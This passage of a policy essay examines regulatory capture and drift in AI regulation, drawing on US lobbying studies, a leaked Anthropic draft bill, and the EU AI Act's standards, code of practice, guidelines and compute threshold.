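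Krawiec's evidence shows that access was unequal, but not that access determined the result. Large banks closed trading desks because of the ban. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on trades that it had described as hedges, and the final rule of December 2013 tightened the hedging exemption even though banks had lobbied for a loose one. The publicity around that loss seems to have influenced the rule more than the banks' many meetings with regulators did. In 2019, under new leadership, the agencies relaxed the rule, partly by dropping a presumption that it covered positions held for less than 60 days. Banks had asked for looser rules, but the new officials may have favored them anyway, so the change could reflect capture, drift or both.

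Lobbyists have another chance to influence a rule when the White House reviews the draft, and a major rule on frontier AI would go through that review twice. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, studied more than 1,500 rules that went through this review. Rules were more likely to change when only business groups lobbied, but not when only public interest groups did. This correlation may not show influence, because businesses may choose to lobby on rules they expect the White House to change.

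### Comments on AI policy

AI companies know more about their models than regulators do, so AI regulation looks vulnerable to information capture. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) checked whether companies use public comments this way. They collected comments from 40 federal dockets about AI, which are the public files for proposed rules or requests for information. They kept 2,664 comments after removing duplicates and anything shorter than two pages.

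They then used language models to find the sources each comment cited. The first column of numbers below, calculated from their estimates, gives the expected number of citations in a comment of typical length. The second compares the number of research articles cited with the number cited in business comments of the same length.

| Commenter | Sources cited | Research articles, relative to business |
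|---|---|---|
| Individual | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Business | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Trade association or coalition | 6.7 | 1.1 |
| Government body | 8.6 | 5.6 |
| Civil society organization | 9.3 | 3.4 |
| University | 9.6 | 8.2 |

Businesses cited less evidence than every other group except individuals, and relied mostly on websites. Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of businesses, so companies may leave some of the legal argument to the associations that represent them. Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that comments alone are a means of information capture.

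Tran and colleagues also looked for commenters who cited their own organization's work. Thirty-eight organizations, from several sectors, accounted for 55% of these citations. When businesses cited their own research, 64% of the citations were to preprints, which haven't yet been peer reviewed, compared with 38.5% for universities. They think any risk of information capture through comments lies with the few organizations that keep introducing their own evidence.

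The results are useful but test information capture only indirectly. Wagner's theory is partly about volume, and comparing comments at equal length removes much of the effect of volume. If a company submits 200 pages and a charity submits ten, the charity can have more citations per page and still have less effect on the agency. A company's most valuable evidence may be unpublished test results, which need no citation. The study also left out supporting documents attached to comments, such as reports.

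Tran and colleagues say they can't measure whether any of the evidence changed a decision. Many of the dockets were requests for information, and many haven't led to a regulation. The study also didn't cover private meetings, where most of the imbalance in the air pollution study arose. A company that had briefed officials in private might have little reason to write a well-referenced comment. At most, the study is good evidence that AI companies weren't winning on the quality of their references.

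### What policy experts thought in early 2024

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, interviewed experts who see more of what happens in private. They conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with people from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, but didn't approach anyone who worked for a company developing general-purpose AI.

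In 15 of the 17 interviews, experts mentioned agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems policymakers pay attention to. Direct advocacy came up in 13, influence over academic research in ten, and control of the information that reaches policymakers in nine. Experts mentioned the industry's high status and its influence on the media in seven interviews each. Most feared that capture would lead to weak regulation or none, and fewer expected large companies to seek strict rules that would keep out competitors.

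Most of the experts didn't think American AI policy had been captured yet. That opinion is nearly three years old and predates the main state laws and federal bills. The interviewer gave the experts a list of possible channels, which may have prompted some answers. The counts show which channels the experts considered important, but not how well those channels worked.

The interviews also show that the Carpenter and Moss test would be hard to apply to AI. When Wei and colleagues asked what regulation should achieve in the public interest, the experts named 14 different goals. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, but other answers included innovation and competitiveness. An agency that relaxed a rule to help domestic companies would serve one of these goals and perhaps damage another.

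A broader study, the AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, identifies 249 instances of what it calls capture mechanisms, including efforts to shape public debate and to avoid existing laws. The catalog is useful, but tactics can fail, so counting them doesn't establish that policy changed.

### Anthropic's draft bill

Companies can also try to settle the details before any regulator gets involved. In October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, describes the bill and sets out the case against it.

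The draft would require outside evaluators to assess frontier developers for catastrophic risk, but evaluators could certify themselves, with no license and no common standards. The bill would never allow the Commerce Department to set standards for evaluators or define a safe model. To block a dangerous model, the department would have to persuade a federal court. The judge would give no deference to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking the model might harm the developer, its users and the public. The bill would also override state frontier AI laws, including California's SB 53.

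Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects evaluators to compete by offering "the least bothersome audits available" at the lowest price. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the court wouldn't have to consider the harm from leaving a dangerous model available. Calvin also thinks the bill would probably make it harder to get a court order against a frontier model. Hashim is strongly critical overall but praises the sections on company security, escapes from containment and automated AI research.

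Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that later proposals would address some of the other problems. Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the company was more worried about unfair treatment by the government than about the government's inability to restrain everyone else. Hashim notes that the executive branch had already targeted Anthropic. That would explain the role for judges, though the same clause would protect a reckless developer equally.

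The draft is evidence of what one company wanted, and it would count as capture only if Congress passed a worse law because of it. But like the lobbying over SB 1047 and the RAISE Act, it weakens the argument that detailed statutes are safer from industry influence than broad ones. Congress has no equivalent of notice and comment, and the public saw the draft only because someone leaked it. If it passed, only another act of Congress could strengthen federal standards.

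The episode also gives supporters of legislation some hope. Cimino promised changes within three days of publication. A bill is short enough for a few specialists to read in an evening, and critics could point to specific clauses. They would have found it much harder to respond to 84 private conversations with an agency.

### Remedies

The easiest remedy is to publish records of who met whom. *Enhancing the Role of Public Interest Organizations in Rulemaking via Pre-Notice Transparency* (Murphy, 2012) focuses on contacts before an agency publishes its draft. The EPA's head promised in 1983 that the agency would operate "in a fishbowl", and a successor later renewed the promise, but the air pollution study shows how unequal access could still be. Publication clearly helps outsiders see what is happening, and Krawiec's research would have been impossible without the Volcker meeting logs, but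 it doesn't give outsiders meetings of their own. An AI regulator would need to publish the documents that companies handed over as well as the names of those it met, with exceptions for dangerous technical details.

Funded public advocates would address the imbalance more directly. California already pays groups that contribute substantially to decisions by its utility regulator. An AI agency could pay independent engineers to check companies' claims about thresholds and tests. Moss and Carpenter cite research suggesting that such programs work best when the advocates have expertise, legitimacy and a common purpose. An AI advocate might lack a common purpose, because groups that want a permanent ban would give it different instructions from groups that want safer products. The book also suggests appointing "devil's advocates" inside agencies to argue against the prevailing view. They would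 be cheaper but would depend on the officials they criticize.

Limits on moving between agencies and industry involve a harder tradeoff. Federal law already bars senior officials from lobbying their former agency for a year. A longer ban would give them less reason to please a future employer, but it would also discourage AI researchers from joining the government, which needs them to carry out a broad mandate. Dwidar and Thomas (2024) observed that research on lobbying had not yet accounted for the role of insider expertise in agency policymaking. An AI agency could reasonably start by paying its staff more and barring them from lobbying for two years after they leave, while still allowing them to do technical work for companies.

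Better pay and careers inside government might also reduce regulators' need for industry's help. Moss and Carpenter cite a comparison of federal agencies in which the more independent ones, including the Food and Drug Administration, had built up their own scientific expertise over decades.

Existing checks help less than their supporters hope. Courts can overturn a rule that lacks evidence, but Wagner found that only 8% of the 90 air pollution rules reached a judgment on appeal. White House reviewers don't specialize in one industry, which may make them harder to capture, but businesses lobby them too. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse has proposed that inspectors general, the watchdogs inside federal agencies, assess whether industry has captured an agency. ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, supports the idea, arguing that courts are poorly suited to making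 that assessment.

Many of these remedies depend on the agency using notice and comment. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Notice and Comment in the Trump Administration* (2026) describes how the current administration has bypassed it. If an agency issued an AI rule without notice and comment, there might be no draft to compare with the final text. A statute could prevent this by requiring notice and comment for any change that loosened the rule, even if it let the agency tighten the rule immediately in an emergency.

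### Evidence that would settle the dispute

Researchers could measure industry's influence on the next AI rule much better if the agency kept every dated draft, from the first internal version to the text after each White House review, and a full log of contacts with the accompanying documents. Before the agency began, the legislators behind the law could also write down what they thought it should achieve and which changes would defeat that purpose, which would give researchers the definition of the public interest that most studies lack.

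Researchers could then compare the requirements that companies opposed with those in the same rule that they didn't oppose. A difference wouldn't be enough to show that industry prevailed, because companies may complain most about badly written requirements. Independent engineers would also have to judge whether each change made the public less safe, without knowing who had asked for it. New York's rulemaking power under the RAISE Act could provide an early case, though a state office that writes mostly reporting rules is a weaker test than an agency that can stop a training run.

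An experiment would provide even stronger evidence. A government could fund public advocates for about half of its AI rulemakings, chosen at random, using the same method as the Gujarat study of pollution auditors. If the final rules were just as strict with and without advocates, unequal resources would probably matter less than critics think. If the rules made without advocates were consistently weaker, and the engineers judged the changes harmful, critics would have most of the proof they need. They would still need to show that companies had asked for those changes, which the meeting logs could confirm or rule out.

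## How the European Union filled in its AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is the fullest test so far of a broad AI law that leaves the details to others. It became law in 2024 with many of its central terms still unsettled. Standards committees took on the details for high-risk systems, which include AI used in hiring, education, credit and policing. Independent experts drafted a code of practice for general-purpose models, and Commission officials wrote guidelines on prohibited practices.

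| Instrument | Due | Arrived | Start of the duties it explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidelines on prohibited practices | Before the bans began | 4 February 2025 | 2 February 2025 |
| Code of practice | 2 May 2025 | 10 July 2025 | 2 August 2025 |
| First harmonised standard | August 2025 | July 2026, with legal effect from October | 2 August 2026, later postponed |

The guidelines were two days late, the code about ten weeks, and the first standard about a year. The delay grew with the number of people who had to agree. Officials could finish the guidelines among themselves, while the standards needed consensus among experts from more than 20 countries. Three cases are too few to prove that this caused the delays, but the explanation fits what the participants describe.

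### What the Commission asked engineers to decide

The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to reduce risks until the remaining risk is "acceptable", use "sufficiently representative" data and achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy. In May 2023, before legislators had agreed on the final text, the Commission asked two private standards organizations, CEN and CENELEC, to turn requirements like these into standards. The request covered ten subjects: risk management, data quality, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. JTC 21, a joint committee the two organizations set up in 2021, writes the standards.

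*Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, cites two academics who found that the EU had never before used harmonised standards to show compliance with fundamental rights. Earlier standards dealt with matters such as how easily a toy catches fire, which engineers can measure. No laboratory test can settle how much more often a hiring program may reject women than men.

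A standard can avoid that question by prescribing a procedure. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for years, gives the example of a standard that requires a fixed number of steps to find and address bias. A company could complete every step and still sell a biased system. JTC 21's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, said the usual focus on process "tends to make enforcement of an outcome harder". A standard under a superintelligence ban could have the same fault if it required a documented review before every large training run but never specified which runs were illegal.

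### Who sits on JTC 21

The committee doesn't publish its membership, so Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn and other public pages for people who claimed to be on it. It found 143. Of these, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies (55% combined). Another 23 came from universities and think tanks (16%) and 13 from civil society (9%). Nearly a quarter of the company representatives worked for American corporations, including four at Microsoft and four at IBM.

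In January 2025 the European Commission acknowledged that industry was "the majority of participants" and called this a functional feature of highly technical standards. In February 2026, however, it told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions, about a March 2025 questionnaire. According to the results, civil society organizations, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the committee's experts. The Commission gave no response rate, and the results are on a standards platform that requires a login.

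The two counts may not conflict. If the 24 consultants called themselves independent, industry's share of the Observatory's sample would fall from 55% to 38%. The sample was also incomplete, since the Commission put the membership at more than 200. If there were exactly 200 members and none of the 57 missing members worked for a company or consultancy, industry's share would be 39%. Consultants looking for clients have more reason than civil servants to advertise their membership on LinkedIn, though the Observatory saw no reason to expect bias in who does.

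Membership counts also don't show who writes the standards. An officer on one national AI committee told the Observatory that about 20 people followed its work and at most five wrote standards. Only national delegations vote on drafts, but large companies can join the national body of every country where they have an office. One expert recalled that people from seven countries who supported the same view turned out to "have the same line manager". Microsoft staff regularly led at least three national delegations.

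These accounts come mostly from critics and anonymous insiders, and groups representing other interests do lead some of the work. The EU funds four organizations to represent small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment. They can't vote, but the small-business group leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, and the trade union confederation leads the committee's task group on inclusiveness. The confederation's EU grant for all its standards work, including AI, averages €366,000 a year, which would pay for only a few experts.

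The best evidence on influence concerns ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organizations should manage their AI. A Microsoft employee had edited it, and according to an expert on both committees, large American technology companies pushed hard for JTC 21 to adopt it. The standard defines "risk" as risk to the organization, so a company could weigh harm to people's rights against lost profit. The Commission ruled the standard unsuitable for the AI Act, and JTC 21 wrote its own, borrowing from the international text only where the two agreed.

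If this account is right, the companies acted deliberately and would have weakened the law had they won. They lost partly because the Commission could compare the proposed standard with a statute that defines risk as harm to health, safety and fundamental rights. A delegate working from a one-sentence ban would have had less to compare it with. The dispute still delayed the work on quality management by more than a year, and some of the Observatory's interviewees suspected that delay was the purpose.

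Outsiders can't check much of this. The Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho. In an April 2026 letter, published as *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she called the lack of public access to JTC 21's agendas, minutes and membership a significant issue. The EU's Court of Justice had ruled in 2024 that the public has an overriding interest in seeing finished harmonised standards. The Commission replied that drafts and minutes aren't law and that publishing them would hurt the business of the standards organizations, which sell standards.

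Anjinho closed the case on November 25, 2026. In the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration and concluded that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them. She also encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness. The decision clears the Commission of neglecting its duties, but it doesn't show that industry had no influence on the drafts.

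### Why the standards were late

Adam Leon Smith, a specialist in AI standards, defends JTC 21 against the charge that it was needlessly slow. He argues that the standards were complex, the organizations had few resources and the schedule was tight from the start. The committee also had to reach consensus among its members, and it was one of the largest and most diverse European standards committees in memory. Some subjects had no established practice to write down, so the committee had to invent methods as well as agree on them.

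Smith adds that late standards are normal in Europe. Revising the EU's cement standard has taken more than a decade, and he says AI is probably a little harder to standardize. Makers of radio equipment waited until 2025 for standards on certain cybersecurity duties, and until then nearly all had to plan for expensive outside assessments.

This is a strong defense of the engineers, but if European standards often come late, the legislators who relied on them could have predicted problems with a law that depends on new standards within two years of taking effect. The critics' explanation could also be true. Consensus takes time partly because each participant can hold out, and companies that prefer weak standards may not mind waiting.

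As early as February 2025, about a dozen Commission officials reviewed every draft standard and found problems with how detailed the requirements were and how the standards fitted together. If standards are late or inadequate, the Act lets the Commission write technical rules itself, known as common specifications. A company that followed them would get the same presumption of compliance as one that followed the standards.

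A year after the review, with the standards already past their August 2025 deadline, the European Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to use this power. It preferred standards that reflected consensus among industry and society. It said it might issue guidance to fill the gap and would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. Writing the specifications would also have required many technical staff. The Act allowed but did not require the Commission to write them, and the standards bodies could reasonably guess that it would wait for their standards.

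In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC took their own steps to speed up the work. Under their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a draft that passed its public consultation could skip the final vote of national members, and the committee would deal with comments in the next version. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that small drafting groups would finish the texts. These changes saved time but put outsiders at a disadvantage. If a consumer group found a loophole during the consultation, the first edition could still take effect with the loophole in it.

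The first standard under the Act, EN 18286, appeared in July 2026. It covers how providers set up and maintain a quality management system, the internal procedures meant to keep a product compliant, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). The trade site Ingenieros.es, in *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026), reports that the Commission announced its listing in the EU's Official Journal on October 19. That was 41 months after the original request. The standard on risk management, which has to deal with the word "acceptable", is further behind. Its expected publication date is March 30, 2027, according to iTeh Standards' catalog entry *AI Risk Management* (2026).

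It is therefore too early to judge whether the standards preserve the law's aim. The decision to reject the international definition of risk is a good sign. But standards for internal procedures are the easiest to agree on, and the unfinished documents cover most of the harder questions about outcomes.

### How missing standards changed the law

The duties for most high-risk systems were due to start on August 2, 2026. As that date approached, companies faced the prospect of fines for failing to meet requirements that nobody had yet spelled out in technical terms. On November 19, 2025, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the Act.

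The proposal made the start date depend on the delegates' progress, as Niestadt (2026) explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament. Once the Commission confirmed that standards or other compliance tools were available, the duties would begin six months later for stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, and 12 months later for AI built into regulated products. Without that confirmation, the duties would begin on December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and on August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

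The Commission carried out no separate impact assessment because it considered the amendments "technical in nature". It estimated that moving the dates would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million. Civil society groups opposed reopening the Act at all. The telecommunications industry wanted more delay, with the duties starting a full year after the standards were ready. CCIA Europe, a lobby group whose members include several of the largest technology companies, preferred fixed dates and proposed using the Commission's two outer limits.

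Parliament and the Council chose those two dates. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records the June 16 vote, with 423 members in favor, 57 against and 174 abstaining. The Council agreed on June 29, and the result became Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which took effect on July 27, six days before the old deadline. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives "the delayed preparation of standards" as one reason.

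| High-risk systems | Original start | New start | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone, such as hiring or credit software | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| Built into regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

The Commission named those dates before CCIA requested them, so the match doesn't show that the lobby group got its way. Fixed dates also help supporters of the law, because slow work by the standards committee can no longer be a formal reason to wait. Supporters gave up the chance of an earlier start, but it probably wouldn't have been much earlier. If the Commission had confirmed that the tools were ready when the risk management standard came out on March 30, 2027, the duties for stand-alone systems would have begun on September 30, two months before the fixed date.

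The delay's longer-lasting drawback comes from how the law treats existing products. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that if a company lawfully sells one unit of a system before the start date, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the high-risk duties until it significantly changes the design. A hiring program that goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore stay exempt for years, although it would have had to comply under the original dates. The delay gives companies 16 more months to qualify products for this exemption, though software that needs frequent redesign won't keep it long.

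Reopening the statute also let legislators narrow the definition of a "safety component", so that an AI feature that only assists users or improves performance doesn't count as high-risk unless its failure could endanger health or safety. They moved most of the rules for AI in machinery into a separate law, where the Commission must add the detailed requirements by August 2028. But they refused the Commission's request to drop the registration requirement for systems that companies had judged not to be high-risk. Cooley (2026), another law firm, reports that companies must still register these systems, through a simpler procedure.

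Legislators also added two bans, on AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent and on those that generate child sexual abuse material, so the amendments didn't only weaken the Act. But the standards bodies' delay gave everyone who disliked a part of the Act a chance to argue about it again, under a deadline that made it hard for Parliament to reject the package.

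### The code of practice

General-purpose models, such as the ones behind chatbots, have separate rules. Providers of the most capable models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", which the Act defines broadly enough to include harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The code of practice explains how providers can do this.

Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs selected by the Commission's AI Office wrote the code of practice. They included the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. Nearly 1,000 organizations and people registered to take part, and the first consultation drew 430 submissions. Participants could comment on drafts and attend working group meetings. Model providers were also invited to workshops with the chairs that other participants did not attend.

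Corporate Europe Observatory predicted in January 2025 that model providers would do most of the work. This overstated their formal role, because the chairs wrote the text, but the group was right about unequal access. Nobody published a full record of the workshops to show which changes came from them.

The public drafts show how the treatment of systemic risk changed. The first, from November 2024, listed six kinds of systemic risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; large-scale manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. By the third draft, in March 2025, only four kinds were compulsory. Discrimination had moved to a list of risks that companies could choose to consider, which angered civil rights groups, and automated AI research no longer had its own heading.

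The final code of July 2025 kept weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation as the four compulsory risks. It partly reversed the change on rights by requiring signatories to look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. Automated AI research remains one of the capabilities they should consider in that search.

Whether this kept to the law's aim depends on which aim is meant. Campaigners against discrimination could reasonably call it drift, since the Act mentions fundamental rights in its definition and the code gives them less weight than the first draft did, while those worried about superintelligence would be fairly satisfied that loss of control stayed on the compulsory list throughout. The code also requires independent outside evaluators for the riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't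 find a qualified evaluator.

The legislature left "systemic risk" to the experts, but their code leaves the most important number, the acceptable amount of that risk, to the companies. Each signatory defines its own risk levels, decides which are acceptable and commits not to go ahead if a model exceeds them. The AI Office can object to a company's choice, but it starts from the company's proposal. This is close to the arrangement in California's SB 53, although the European process was much longer.

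One of the code's commitments requires companies to assign responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and checking risks. In October 2026, more than a year after the code appeared, the Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report on how to interpret that commitment. It includes a detailed checklist and sets out priorities for companies. A provider's compliance staff may therefore consult the Act, the code and a report on the code before they find a specific instruction.

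About two dozen companies had signed the code by August 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. No major Chinese developer signed. Meta refused, complaining of legal uncertainty and of measures that went beyond the Act. Its refusal suggests that the code wasn't simply what industry wanted, though Meta released many of its models for anyone to download, which gives a developer less control over them.

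Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and show compliance another way. The duties began in August 2025, but the AI Office couldn't enforce them until August 2, 2026. It can now demand information, test models, restrict their sale and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. This is an early sign of enforcement, but it doesn't yet show whether the Commission would block a model.

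The Act also lets the Commission formally approve the code and give it "general validity" across the EU. A complainant asked the European Ombudsman why the Commission hadn't done so. Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies* (2026) describes the resulting inquiry, which also covered whether the code and the Commission's guidelines were consistent, including on energy reporting. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026) reports that Ombudswoman Anjinho urged the Commission in October to meet the Act's aims on energy use. Energy had been much less prominent than catastrophic risk in the drafting, and a delegate with many aims can easily neglect the less prominent ones.

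Gardhouse and colleagues expect the Act to be weakened more broadly. They argue that the discretion it leaves to providers, together with industry's role in writing standards, could weaken its limits on AI agents. They also think governments are struggling to pay for the expertise that supervision requires. Their argument is more a prediction than a finding, and the AI Office has had its full powers for only four months.

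### The ban on reading workers' emotions

The Act's prohibitions are the closest it comes to simple bans. One of them forbids AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explains this and the other bans in more than 130 pages. The consultation beforehand drew roughly 400 replies, nearly half of them from industry and about 6% from individual citizens.

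| Question | Statute | Guidelines | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| What may the system not analyze? | The ban sets no limit | Only biometric data, such as faces, voices or typing rhythm | Narrower |
| Are job applicants protected? | Not mentioned | Yes, during recruitment too | Wider |
| What counts as a medical reason? | Not defined | Treatment, but not general monitoring for stress or burnout | Stricter |
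| What counts as a safety reason? | Not defined | Protecting life and health, but not preventing theft or fraud | Stricter |
| May staff use it in training? | Not mentioned | Yes, if the results can't affect their assessment or promotion | Narrower |

The first row matters most. Under the guidelines, an employer may not use software to detect anger in workers' voices, but the ban doesn't stop the employer from scanning their emails for anger. The Commission had a legal argument for this distinction. Elsewhere, the Act defines an "emotion recognition system" as one that relies on biometric data, and the preamble mentions biometric data when it explains the ban. But the sentence that contains the ban doesn't use the defined term, so someone reading only that sentence could reasonably think it covered emails.

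Workers have much the same interest in not being monitored by either method. Language models have also become far better at interpreting text since legislators wrote the ban, so text-based monitoring, which the Commission considers outside the ban, is now more useful to employers. Data protection law may still forbid it, and a court could reject the Commission's reading, since guidelines don't bind judges. Until a court does, text-based monitoring is the legally safer choice for employers.

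On the other points, the Commission mostly resisted readings that would have weakened the ban. For example, it did not interpret "safety" to include the safety of company property, which would have let a shop monitor its cashiers' faces for signs of dishonesty. The guidelines look like a faithful attempt to apply the ban, with one significant gap that came from borrowing a definition. A ban on superintelligence could have a similar gap if the delegate borrowed its definition from a law written for other purposes.

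The guidelines also arrived early enough to be useful. The ban had already begun, but companies couldn't be fined for breaking it until August 2025, which gave them six months to read the guidelines first. Of the three instruments, only the guidelines needed no agreement from anyone outside the Commission.

When legislators added the ban on sexual images in 2026, they put much more of the detail in the law itself. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's text lists which parts of the body count as intimate and excludes cartoonish depictions. Under the preamble, even if a system's maker didn't intend such images, the ban applies if they are a foreseeable result and the maker hasn't taken "reasonable and adequate" precautions. Someone will still have to decide what is adequate. The preamble also limits the ban to providers putting a system on the market or into service, so it doesn't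 cover developing the technical ability to make such images. The lawyer Katalina Hernandez expects an AGI ban to copy this gap from the Act.

### The 10^25 threshold

For general-purpose models, legislators put a numerical threshold in the Act itself. A provider whose model is trained using more than 10^25 floating-point operations comes under the rules on systemic risk. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. It can argue that its model is an exception, which the Commission can accept or reject.

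The number was ready on time because it was in the statute, but the Commission still had to explain how to apply it. All computation that improves the model before release counts under the preamble, including later training and the creation of artificial training data. Under guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes responsible as a provider if it uses more than a third of the original training computation. If the original model took 3 × 10^25 operations, the threshold is 10^25, so a developer that used 9 × 10^24 operations to make the model much more capable would stay below it.

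Training computation is only a rough guide to ability. DeepSeek-V3, which a Chinese company released in December 2024, performed about as well as leading American models on many tests. It used 37 billion parameters for each token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. The standard estimate is

6 × 3.7 × 10^10 × 1.48 × 10^13 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations,

or about a third of the threshold. The Act has a remedy for capable models below the line, because the Commission can designate one as a systemic risk on other grounds, such as its test results or its number of users. But it has to investigate each model separately, while the threshold works automatically.

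The threshold now also covers many more models. When negotiators agreed on it in December 2023, only one or two models were thought to be above it. By mid-2025, the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30. Developers who think this is too many would like the Commission to raise the threshold, which it can do by delegated act. The law firms' summaries of the Digital Omnibus list no change to it.

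The Commission can raise or lower the threshold, whereas the limit on lead in children's products can move in only one direction, and the Act gives some support for each choice. The Commission must take account of better training methods, which would justify a lower number. But the threshold stands for "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the level of ability it describes rises as the best models improve. The Commission could raise the threshold to 10^26 and say it was following the statute closely, even though models that legislators had considered risky in 2024 would no longer be covered automatically. Campaigners who want a fixed limit on AI would need a definition that doesn't compare each model with the current best.

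## Whether regulators keep to the purpose of a ban

If the Commission raised the AI Act's threshold to 10^26 because its own staff thought 10^25 was too strict, the rule would become weaker even though no company had asked for the change. Officials, later politicians, or the experts who decide what to measure can cause a law to lose its purpose in this way.

### Officials, successors and experts

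Some officials disagree with the law they carry out, or think parts of it waste their time. Congress can pass another law to correct them, but it often can't agree on one, as McCubbins, Noll and Weingast explain in *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy* (1989). In one version of their model, the House, the Senate and the President each have a preferred policy, and all three must agree to change the law.

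Suppose the House wants a training limit of 10^25 operations, the Senate 10^26 and the President 10^27, and they settle on 10^26. The agency then writes 5 × 10^26 into its rule. The House and Senate want to restore 10^26, but the President prefers the new limit and vetoes the correction. The agency could choose any limit between 10^25 and 10^27, and at least one of the three would block a return to 10^26. If it chose 10^28, all three would want a lower limit, but they would be bargaining from a new starting point and might not get back to 10^26.

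The example does not include courts. An agency can't override a number in a statute, so the model applies best to a broad mandate, which has no number to compare the agency's rule with.

McCubbins and colleagues conclude that legislators have to control an agency before it decides, through rules about who may sue, who has the burden of proof and which offices can block a decision. Legislators can also wait for a "fire alarm", meaning a complaint from the people the law was supposed to help. This saves them from having to watch the agency themselves, but it works only if the agency believes that someone will act on the complaint. Bawn, in *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions*, adds that the people raising the alarm are by definition people with a stake in the decision. Under a superintelligence ban, there would also be few complaints, because the ban is meant to help nearly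 everyone but hardly anyone would notice a change in how an agency counts training operations.

Later politicians can also redirect an agency that has followed its instructions. Murray Horn and Kenneth Shepsle raised this problem in a 1989 commentary on the same article. The controls that keep an agency close to today's Congress and President pass to their successors, who may want something else. MacDonald and McGrath, in *A Race for the Regs*, call this "coalitional drift". When one party holds Congress and the White House, its legislators have little to fear from a broad delegation, but that control eventually ends, and the next coalition inherits the same broad power. MacDonald and McGrath expect these legislators to demand regulations quickly, while their side still controls the agency.

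Experts can change a law's aim without a political motive. Suppose a statute forbids any AI system that could disempower humanity. The agency's scientists have a good test of whether a model can break into computer networks, but no test of whether it could take over a country. After a few years, the rule is mostly about hacking because that is what they could measure. The scientists may also estimate that a forbidden system is very unlikely to hurt anyone and see no reason to stop it. The FDA did something similar with a ban on substances that cause cancer.

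### The Delaney Clause

In 1958 Congress amended the food law to add a clause named after Representative James Delaney of New York. The clause bars officials from treating a food additive as safe if it causes cancer in people or animals. Congress put nearly the same words into a 1960 law on color additives, which covers dyes in food, drugs and cosmetics.

Officials weigh how much of a substance people consume and how large a safety margin they need, except when the hazard is cancer. In that case they decide whether an appropriate test shows that the substance causes cancer, and if it does, the ban follows automatically. Arthur Flemming, the cabinet secretary in charge of the FDA, defended this arrangement in 1960. He argued that nobody knew how to set a safe dose of a carcinogen, so once scientists had found that a substance caused cancer, "the limits of judgment have been reached". If scientists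 later learned how to set a safe dose, he said, the government would ask Congress for the power to do so.

By the 1980s the FDA thought it could estimate such risks, but it didn't wait for Congress. In 1986 it approved two dyes, Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19, for cosmetics such as lipstick and face powder, although both caused cancer in laboratory animals. A panel of government scientists had estimated the lifetime cancer risk to users at no more than 1 in 19 billion for the orange dye and 1 in 9 million for the red one. The FDA called such risks "so trivial as to be effectively no risk" and claimed an inherent power to ignore any risk below 1 in a million.

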